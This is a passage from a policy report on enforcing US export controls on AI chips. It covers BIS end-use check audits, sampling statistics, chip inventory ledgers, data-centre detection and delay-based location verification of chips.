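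BIS told the auditors that the step should take days, and blamed the delays on its workload after the Russia sanctions. The longest delay was 706 days. Only eight of the 94 checks led to an addition to the Unverified List. In one case, the company did not answer the request for a check and had no office in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it.

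Adding a company to the watch list late undoes much of the benefit of a timely visit. If an officer found an empty hall in Shanghai three months after delivery, but the company was not added to the watch list until a year later, it could have ordered a second batch of chips without extra scrutiny in the meantime.

### How many shipments BIS checks

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. The total was about a quarter higher than the annual average for fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS recorded 2,988 checks in all. It covers every kind of good that BIS controls, and BIS does not report AI chips separately.

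The best evidence on China comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June. The auditors tracked the outcome of all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024, and compared that number with the total of about 9.35 million exports to the two places over the same five years.

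| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.005% |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.004% |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.003% |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.012% |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.010% |

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's system, and 23 of those had never taken place. Those 23 covered goods worth $1.75 million in total. BIS had the descriptions of the goods redacted, so we can't tell whether any were AI chips, but at the 2025 price that sum would have bought only about 56 H100s. The finding is therefore weak evidence of a large leak. It is much stronger evidence of poor management, because senior officials learned of the missed checks from the auditors.

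Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists had not closed the files. BIS guidance gives them 10 days to submit a favourable result and five days for an unfavourable or unverified one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. Because of these delays, 13 checks had not led to the watch-list entries they should have produced, and five had not led to an investigation. BIS added the missing companies or opened investigations after the auditors pointed out the omissions.

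The five- and ten-day deadlines start when the specialist receives the officer's findings, whereas the IAEA's timeliness goals limit the time between a diversion and its discovery. A specialist could meet the BIS deadline every time and still report on servers that had left the building two years earlier.

BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to monitor verifications from approval to closure and to report their status to senior management. It disputed their wider conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. That is reasonable, and investigators did uncover the Super Micro scheme. But the auditors called end-use checks the main way BIS verifies that exported goods have stayed where they belong.

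### What random checks would catch

The IAEA's sampling formula shows how much detection such numbers could buy if BIS picked shipments at random. With shipments in place of containers, the chance that the checks of fiscal 2024 would have missed all of 100 diverted shipments is

(1 − 174/1,786,369)^100 ≈ 0.99

so random checks would have found at least one of them about 1% of the time. For a 50% chance, BIS would have needed about 12,300 checks in China and Hong Kong, nearly seven times as many as it made in the whole world in fiscal 2025. A 90% chance would have taken about 40,700.

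BIS gave a good answer to this in its reply to the May audit. Most American exports are outside its authority or pose no risk, so the share of all exports it checks is a poor measure of how well it covers the dangerous ones. BIS picks shipments to check by risk, and it argued that its choices were good, because almost 20% of the checks related to Russia and Belarus ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating.

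The same formula shows how good the targeting would have to be. Suppose specialists could set aside a pool of suspicious shipments that contained every diverted one, then picked 174 from it at random. The last column assumes one buyer diverts a significant quantity in five shipments of 25 servers each.

| Shipments in the pool | Chance of finding one of 100 diverted shipments | Chance of finding one of 5 |
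|---|---|---|
| 1,786,369 (no targeting) | 1% | 0.05% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 62% |

Targeting can therefore make a small number of checks effective. It should also be easier for AI chips than for most goods, because exporters declare each shipment's classification and specialists can filter by it. But the figures are upper limits, because they assume that the officer arrives after the diversion and recognises it, and that BIS uses all 174 checks on AI chips. They also leave out chips that smugglers declare as something else, as in Operation Gatekeeper, or that reach China through Malaysia.

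### Whether the targeting works

The 20% figure is inconclusive. Of the 676 checks behind it, 94 were unverified and 38 unfavourable, so officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6%. An unverified rating may mean that a shell company has vanished, or only that a manager did not reply. Senate staff reported a similar combined share for all of the bureau's checks, about 25%, which suggests that these ratings are common wherever officers look.

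Some evidence also suggests that checks were not concentrated where the risk of diversion was highest. Combined exports from four American chip makers to Armenia, a known route to Russia, were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 together, BIS made five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia and none in neighbouring Georgia. The exports were ordinary chips, not AI processors. The Senate staff attributed the gap in checks mainly to a shortage of officers.

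BIS could test its targeting by choosing a small share of its visits, say one in twenty, at random from all shipments of advanced chips. If random visits found violations 1% of the time and targeted visits 6%, that would show that specialists can identify riskier shipments. If the two rates were similar, the targeting would add nothing. BIS would also need to publish ratings by type of good and record why specialists chose each shipment. It should count how many companies later exposed as diverters had received a favourable rating, because even a high rate of unfavourable ratings doesn't show how many diversions officers checked but missed.

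The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check to reduce the risk effectively. The IAEA answers this question with its detection probabilities. BIS refused, saying that the number depends on changing priorities and officers' access, and that a target would push staff to rush visits. The Inspector General replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks, and asked it to reconsider.

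BIS is right that inspectors can meet a quota with quick, useless visits. The IAEA has the same problem and deals with it by setting the required quality of measurement as well as the number of items to check. Without an estimate of how many checks are enough, Congress can't tell whether 1,840 checks is a tenth of the number BIS needs or twice that number.

### Permission to visit

In China, the Ministry of Commerce decides whether a BIS officer may visit a company. After years of American complaints, the two governments reached an understanding on procedures for these visits, FreightWaves reported in *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. But by October 2022, the Chinese government had not allowed a check for over two years, according to a BIS official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

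The figures for 2020 to 2022 include Hong Kong, where BIS has its own officer, and count every check that BIS approved, whether or not anyone carried it out. On the mainland, officers probably verified almost nothing in the two years before the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips.

On the day it announced those controls, 7 October 2022, BIS also raised the price of refusal. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes two waiting periods:

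1. If a requested check has not taken place within 60 days, BIS adds the company to the Unverified List.
2. If the host government's lack of cooperation blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List and removed nine whose bona fides it had verified.

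The threat worked, at least for a while. Chinese companies began asking American officials in Beijing for visits, Pan reported for the South China Morning Post. Two months after the change, BIS head Alan Estevez said the Chinese ministry had become more forthcoming, but that such shifts had happened before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Officers completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year. This is the clearest sign that a country without treaty rights can still win access, provided the company being visited has something to lose.

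The policy is slow even when it works as intended. The two periods add up to 120 days, after which BIS only begins the listing process. In that time, 1,000 H100s already in operation could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. A company in China also has weeks to prepare for a BIS visit, long enough to borrow servers from another site, whereas a state under an Additional Protocol usually gets a day's notice.

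The threat has probably weakened since. BIS's regulations allow it to list a company because of a government's sustained refusal, but the 60-day periods come from a policy memorandum, which officials can set aside without changing any rule. The Commerce Department's guide for exporters to China, which covers rules up to December 2024, gives no deadline and states only that a company "may" face closer scrutiny or a listing if it prevents a check.

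A deadline also matters little if BIS has stopped listing companies. According to Warren's letter, it made no additions to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, after adding 465 entries in 2023. She cited a Reuters report that the bureau had held off listing more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks. Warren opposes the administration, but her count of additions comes from the government's published notices. A Chinese company that turned away an officer in the spring of 2026 would have had reason to expect no consequences.

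BIS would not need the list for H200s. It expected the January rule to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year. If it approved all of them, one visit per licence every three months would come to about 400 a year, fewer than a quarter of the checks it already makes. BIS could make those visits a condition of each licence and refuse the next batch to any buyer who blocked one. Getting the Chinese government to accept the visits would be harder, since 400 would be more than twice the number of post-shipment verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024.

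### Staff and money

BIS has long said that it makes few checks because it has few people to make them. During the May audit's review period, it had 11 export control officers abroad, one analyst, and two agents in the United States for the Sentinel trips. Kessler (2026) told a House committee in written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026. He also told the committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

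Whether Congress has underfunded BIS depends on the measure. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, BIS funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The Senate staff, adjusting for inflation and counting only core export control work, found that the budget had been flat since 2010 while the number of licences to process doubled. Both findings can be true, since part of the new money paid for an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs, which fits with its refusal to estimate how many checks it needs.

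The bureau lost 101 employees, or 19% of its workforce, after 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers and most of the senior licensing managers, according to the Bloomberg report. Its budget rose by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase went to enforcement. More officers abroad will be of limited use if too few people remain in Washington to select shipments, set licence conditions and act on what the officers find.

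The administration asked for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Kessler testified that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and the number of officials overseas from 25 to 65. The bureau may not receive the full amount. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $303 million, as Axios reported in *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the bureau received $235 million.

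Even the full request would not make random checking practical. If the 11 officers posted in late 2024 made all the checks credited to posted officers in fiscal 2025, each made about 147. At that rate, 65 officers would make about 9,600 checks a year worldwide. A 50% chance of finding one of 100 diverted shipments to China and Hong Kong would require 12,300.

The money would buy much better coverage if BIS checked only AI chips, because large numbers of them sit in relatively few buildings. With its current 1,840 checks, BIS could visit 460 data centres every three months, and with 9,600 it could visit 2,400. To do this, it would need a list of the data centres and the chips that should be in each.

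## Keeping count of chips after export and finding undeclared ones

For most foreign data centres with American AI chips, BIS has no list of what should be inside. Nobody has declared a starting inventory for these sites, and most of their owners have no duty to report what arrives and leaves. With those records, chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are whole objects with serial numbers and a physical count should match the books exactly.

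### The records that exist

| Record | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications: quantity, buyer, declared use | BIS | whether the chips are still there |
| Export filings: each shipment leaving the United States | BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs | shipments between foreign countries |
| Sales records | chip makers, server makers, distributors, resellers | what the buyer did next |
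| Inventory logs and half-yearly reports | Data Center Validated End Users and BIS | every site outside the programme |

An inspector could compare the chips in a building with the licence and export records, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that those records show total past shipments, not current stock. The general record-keeping rules for exporters do not require inventory logs. Export filings also miss servers assembled in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Malaysia, because those servers never leave an American port.

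The exception is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which BIS created in October 2024. Once BIS approves a foreign data centre, American companies can ship chips to it without a licence for each order. In return, the operator keeps inventory logs and reports to BIS twice a year on its stock and when the chips arrived, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government must also assure the US government that the technology will be safe. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the operator may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

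This comes close to nuclear accounting, with a named place, a stock list, controlled transfers and some consent from the host state. But it covers only operators that seek the status, and the reports come half as often as a three-month deadline would require.

The programme has probably survived the rule of November 2026. It is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the formal removal of that rule does not end it. The new rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the programme, but the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes no change to the programme.

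The November rule also creates some new records. In Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries it covers because of diversion risk, the licence requirement applies to transfers within the country, so BIS will learn of lawful resales there. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS could use those applications to ask for a full inventory, which would give it a starting count of chips at some of the most important sites.

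### How a chip ledger would work

A ledger for exported chips could borrow most of its design from nuclear accounts:

1. Each data centre, warehouse and repair depot is an accounting area, with one company answerable for it. Chips in transit stay on the sender's books until the receiver confirms delivery.
2. The company declares its opening stock by serial number, including chips it bought before the ledger began.
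3. Sender and receiver both report every transfer, so that a false entry needs two liars.
4. A failed chip leaves the books only when the maker or an approved recycler confirms that it has arrived.
5. The company counts its stock every three months.
6. Inspectors check a random sample of the count.

Here is one quarter at a site that starts with 10,000 chips in servers of eight:

| Entry | Chips |
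|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| 100 new servers | +800 |
| Replacements for failed chips | +11 |
| 50 servers sold to another declared site | −400 |
| Failed chips returned to the maker | −11 |
| Stock the site should hold | 10,400 |
| Stock counted | 10,272 |
| Unaccounted for | 128 |

The missing 128 chips are 16 servers, or 1.2% of the stock. A loss of that relative size would not trigger an alarm at a plutonium plant with a 1% measurement error, but here the operator has 128 serial numbers to explain. The servers might be stuck in customs or in a building next door. The other site's books would show whether it received all 50 servers it bought. The loss is about an eighth of the significant quantity proposed here for exports, so BIS would have to add up discrepancies across sites, which no single operator can do.

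The obvious way to hide a slow diversion is to report the missing chips as failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 11 a quarter, as in the example. The rate is based on about five replacements a year, so other sites may differ a good deal, but one that wrote off 300 chips a quarter would justify a visit. Repairs can also expose unreported transfers, for example when a chip registered to a Malaysian data centre comes back to the maker from somebody else.

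### Checking the count

An operator who has sold chips to a smuggler can report that they are all present. By the IAEA's sampling formula, an inspector who wants a 90% chance of detecting that 1,000 of 10,000 chips are missing needs to check only 23, each in a different server. If better algorithms cut the significant quantity from 1,000 chips to 330 after a year and 110 after two, the inspector has to check about 70 and then about 210.

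These numbers are valid only if the inspector can recognise a fake. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants stuck copied serial-number labels on replica servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present, look for signs of tampering on labels, and test equipment to make sure it runs.

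Attestation is a stronger test than checking serial numbers. Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key, which a working chip can use to answer a random challenge that a replica could not. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. Nuclear inspectors also have to guard against plants borrowing material from a neighbouring plant on the day of a visit, which is possible because plutonium from one plant can stand in for plutonium from another. Attestation would expose a borrowed chip because each chip answers with its own key.

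Electricity bills offer a crude check for large frauds, since servers that do not work draw no power. If half the servers in a busy hall were replicas, the site would use about half the electricity expected from its ledger. The bills would probably not reveal that a tenth of the chips were missing, because ordinary changes in workload can change electricity use by as much.

### A registry and private auditors

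Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, covering re-exports from third countries as well as American exports. Seven of the eight AI treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

Chip records could start at the factory. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking each new chip from fabrication to installation, along with controls on transfers and factories, would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under supervision. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial barriers, which are harder to overcome than the technical ones when chips are exported.

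Customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, or from small resellers that get their stock from a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. American law binds foreign resellers, but BIS may need the local government's help to inspect their records. A registry would therefore be most reliable for direct sales and less reliable after each resale.

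Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS supplement its staff by accrediting private auditors to check documents and visit data centres. No accreditation system exists yet. Grunewald and Onni Aarne set out the idea in more detail in March 2026. Private auditors could cover many more sites than BIS's few officers abroad, but if exporters choose and pay them, they have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a random sample of their visits. Private auditors are also no harder to deceive than official inspectors, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly showed their replicas to both.

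Auditors could also pick chips at random and trace each one's chain of custody through the paperwork, from the maker's contract and the bill of lading to the receiving log at the data centre, checking that names, quantities and destinations agree. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already trace goods in this way. Following every chip through every reseller would be impractical, so Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to check that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. It works poorly against anyone who can forge documents.

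Their ratings of the methods that bear on a physical count are:

| Method | In use today? | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | yes | high | high |
| Random return request | no | high | moderate |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | something similar | medium | moderate, for the set-up only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | something similar | medium | moderate |
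| Chain-of-custody sampling | something similar | low | low |

A "high" rating means state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. The researchers based the ratings on their judgement, not on tests, and weighed costs in general terms without estimating them for each method. "High" seems generous for on-site inspections as BIS now conducts them, given the replicas.

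The two video methods are cheaper than visits, but an operator could replace the camera's picture with an AI-generated one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving each camera a cryptographic identity and placing it in view of another camera. In a live tour, the auditor would give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

### Asking for a chip back

Under random return requests, BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry and tell each owner to send that chip to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit. Because BIS picks the chip, the owner cannot choose a convenient one to show. Inspectors also do not have to travel or negotiate entry to a building for the initial check.

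Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would hardly notice the burden, since returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that failures already cause. But the burden depends on how likely BIS wants to be to find missing chips. For a 90% chance of finding 1,000 missing chips every three months, it would have to recall 0.23% of all registered chips each quarter, or 0.92% a year, which is twice the replacement rate in the supercomputing study. Accepting a 50% chance would cut recalls to about 0.28% a year, still more than half the replacement rate. That is not negligible, but it seems bearable, particularly if BIS lends owners spare chips from a reserve, as the two researchers suggest.

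Hong Kong is about four hours by air from Singapore, so smugglers might be able to bring back one chip within the 48 hours allowed, though not dozens at once. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, whose records make it harder to hide where a parcel was sent from. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot a replica or a chip carrying another chip's serial number. To limit the cost, BIS could begin with a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

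### The chips nobody has traced

Even a perfect ledger would cover only the chips somebody had entered in it. Epoch AI's count of chip owners is the best public measure of what is missing, and Koopmanschap and Barten use it to estimate how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million have other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown.

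Most of the 4.5 million are therefore not suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is loose, since a million chips as fast as H100s would amount to 1,000 significant quantities.

Tracing a chip's owner is also much easier than finding the chip. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large sites. A cloud company with a million chips on several continents could lose 1,000 of them without changing the ownership figures.

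### Chinese-made chips and chips from before the rules

Nuclear safeguards had to deal with states that could make their own undeclared material, as Iraq tried to do before 1991. For AI chips the question arises mainly in China, which makes its own. A balance for China would be

stock = licensed imports + imports from before the controls + Chinese-made chips + diverted chips − retired chips

BIS has good information about a country's licensed chip imports but poor information about its other chips. Suppose Chinese factories had produced the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and outside analysts knew that number to within 20%. The uncertainty would be 100,000 H100s, or a hundred significant quantities, so a large diversion could go undetected. Inspectors can count the chips in a single building without measurement error, but any estimate of a whole country's stock will have some.

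Chinese-made chips also make evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. A satellite picture of an unfamiliar data centre in China does not show whose chips are inside, and a strong new Chinese model does not prove that its developer used smuggled ones. An export agency therefore has to look for diversion among the buyers whose chips should still be in Malaysia or Singapore.

Until November 2026, companies could sell advanced chips to many Malaysian and Singaporean buyers without a licence, so 2,000 unlicensed chips found in a Malaysian data centre may be lawful. An operator could also pass off chips sold illegally after that date as older stock, unless the maker's records showed when they were sold.

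BIS could fix this by requiring a full declaration of chip stocks for any new licence, much as states declare all their nuclear material when a safeguards agreement starts. The problem also shrinks as newer chips make up more of the world's computing capacity.

### Finding data centres from above

Chips missing from the records have to be found, and large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes a row of cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual beside such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

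A site with 1,000 chips needs only air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The best evidence for the 10-megawatt limit for detection is Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

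Four misses are weak evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis, that more effort might detect smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The conversion into chips is also rough. At their figure of about one kilowatt per H100, 10 megawatts would supply about 10,000 chips, but at Parshall's figure of about 1.6 kilowatts, which includes cooling, it would supply only about 6,000. Both numbers are well above the 1,000 chips that an export agency should care about, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who works at concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

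### Finding data centres through the power grid

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. In a November 2026 study, Parshall examined whether American utilities could find an undeclared site with only 16 H100s. Such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts almost constantly, as much as 20 households, while most businesses use far less power at night. In a sample of 796 commercial buildings with average loads above 50 kilowatts, only six used power as steadily as an AI site.

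Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s thieves in British Columbia were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year to grow cannabis, at some 4,000 sites that each used about 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility applied the principle of material accountancy to electricity, comparing the power entering each line with the power recorded by customers' meters on that line, and this helped reduce the theft by more than 80%.

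A careful operator would instead put the chips behind the electricity meter of a factory or large office. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, since a bigger share would attract notice. On that basis, Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit hosts at random. The table gives Parshall's figures for how many visits a year they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years.

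| Size of the covert training run | Sites of 16 chips | Sites of 128 chips | Sites of 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 24,112 visits (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁷ operations | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, any of which can expose the network. Large sites are easier to find because few hosts use enough power to hide them. Parshall compares the number of inspections needed with the roughly 30,000 a year that the US workplace-safety agency makes. In the worst case for inspectors, where the owner hides small groups of chips inside very large hosts, detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations would take almost 40,000 visits a year.

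Two years is too slow for export controls. If a smuggler split 1,000 diverted chips among 62 sites, inspectors who wanted a 90% chance of finding at least one site within three months would have to visit about 8,600 of the 235,000 hosts each quarter. That would be about 34,000 visits a year, more than 18 times as many end-use checks as BIS makes worldwide.

Parshall's figures also rest on optimistic assumptions. One is that every visit to a host with hidden chips finds them. If only half did, inspectors would need about twice as many visits. The figures leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. The most important assumption is that inspectors can trust the meters, which is reasonable for an American agency working in the United States but not for one looking for chips in China.

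Between those extremes are countries such as Malaysia, whose national utility used smart meters to find more than 5,000 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025. Its government has some of the tools it would need to find undeclared data centres. The November 2026 rule gives it a reason to use them, since BIS warned that it might impose new licence requirements or import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

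Governments can also ask data centre operators to declare their sites. On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of every American data centre of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A megawatt runs 600 to 1,000 H100s, which is close to one significant quantity. The survey is meant to improve estimates of electricity use and would not cover sites abroad, but some smugglers claim that their customers are American, as intermediaries allegedly did in Operation Gatekeeper. If BIS could compare the survey with sales records, it could easily spot a buyer who had ordered 5,000 H100s for an American site that filed no return.

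## Confirming where a chip is from a distance

A running chip connected to a network can supply evidence of its location, which could spare inspectors many visits. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is close.

### Measuring distance by delay

The check uses the same secret key that would let an inspector tell a working chip from a replica. It has four steps:

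1. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that key could have produced.
4. The server works out the greatest possible distance, which is the signal speed × the round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 ms after the server sends it a number, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler cannot record an old reply and play it back, because the server sends a different number each time.

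The distance is an upper limit because cables rarely run straight, routers briefly hold messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond, whatever its cause, adds 100 km to the radius, so an owner who deliberately slows the replies can only make the chip look farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that slowed replies might leave a range of possible locations as wide as the globe, which would itself be a warning sign.

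Suppose BIS wants to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur is in China. A server in Singapore, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, would get a reply from the chip in 3 ms over a perfectly straight fibre. If real cables and equipment tripled that to 9 ms, the chip would still have to be within 900 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km away. If smugglers had taken the chip to Shenzhen, 2,600 km from Singapore, a reply through fibre would take at least 26 ms.

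More servers narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the radius of all of them. A 14 ms reply to a server in Bangkok would put the same chip within 1,400 km of that city and rule out southern Sumatra, which is within 900 km of Singapore but more than 1,800 km from Bangkok. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent them from cloud companies.

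The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server in the city would need a reply within 1.3 ms to show that the chip had not been moved across the border, which leaves little time for network detours.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than delay-based checks, but it is easy to fool. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GPS can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but someone can fake its signals for about $200. The signals also often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Tracking by phone masts and wifi routers can be accurate to 50 to 500 metres, but it usually requires an added antenna and relies on insecure infrastructure. Delay-based checks are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km, which an export agency can accept if it mainly needs to know which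 country a chip is in.

IAPS warns that a well-equipped adversary could use private fibre with no other traffic to reply faster than the verifier expects. This would fool a system that estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, but not one that relies on the speed of light. A cautious verifier would also allow for signals sent through air, which cover almost 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 9 ms reply puts the chip within 1,350 km of Singapore, still well short of Hainan.

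### What a reply proves

A valid reply proves that a particular key was used within a particular radius of a landmark server. Normally the key is inside the chip, so the chip is there too. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very hard to remove without highly specialised tools. A government laboratory might be able to remove it, and anyone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the timings. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two safeguards: a registry that ties each chip to a declared place, and a dense network of servers near countries where diversion is likely.

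Even with these safeguards, the system would not be tamper-proof. Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it only needs to meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering should leave evidence. That standard seems right for smuggling brokers, who would have to extract keys from hundreds of chips without damaging them, but it is less reassuring against a state.

A reply does not show who is using the chip. A chip still replies from the right place if a forbidden customer rents it over a network, or if its lawful owner has sold it to the data centre next door. The method detects diversion to a wrong place, but not to a wrong user or purpose.

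The check also provides no information about chips that are in crates or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that it starts working only when someone installs the chip and connects it, so a diversion during shipping goes unnoticed. In the known smuggling cases, servers often moved on this way, straight from an intermediary's warehouse.

### Silence as a signal

IAPS says regulators should treat chips that stop reporting as suspicious. Someone who moves a chip to China can either let it answer the server's challenges, which reveals a delay that is too long, or keep it offline, which leaves a gap in the record. If it stays offline, the detection time depends on how often the server sends a challenge and how many missed replies it takes to raise an alarm. The table gives the longest detection time, which is for a chip that disappears just after answering.

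| Challenges | Alarm after one missed reply | Alarm after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 day | 3 days |
| Weekly | 7 days | 21 days |
| Monthly | 30 days | 90 days |

Monthly challenges with three allowed misses only just meet the three-month interval for 1,000 diverted chips. They are too slow for 100,000 chips, which could finish a large training run in six to nine weeks. Weekly challenges meet both deadlines.

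Daily challenges could expose a diversion before the new holder runs a model on the chips, which no schedule of visits can do. The chips stop responding when someone unplugs the servers, and shipping and installing them elsewhere takes at least a few days. An alarm after three days of silence could therefore come in time, if officials act at once. This works only for chips that were already in service.

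Chips that have never responded need a separate deadline. BIS could require every exported chip to respond from its declared site within, say, 60 days of shipment. In the Super Micro case, many servers had allegedly reached China by mid-May 2025. Under that rule, their failure to respond would have become a violation by mid-July, five months before the Commerce Department inspection, and the replicas in the warehouse could not have responded for them. A 60-day deadline would still be far too long to prevent anyone from running an existing model.

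False alarms should be manageable. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a site with 10,000 chips would replace one about every eight days, whereas the theft of 1,000 chips would stop 125 servers from responding. If the site passed stolen chips off as broken and only doubled its reported failure rate, it would need 22 years to divert 1,000. Spreading the theft over 22 sites would cut that to a year, which is another reason to add up losses across owners.

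Power cuts and network faults are a bigger nuisance because they can stop every chip in a building from responding at once. Some lawful sites also keep their chips off the internet for security, so those chips would never respond. Both cases need another kind of check.

### Tests and Nvidia's tracking software

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method worked in a trial on Nvidia's H100, with a feature that companies already use commercially to prove a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

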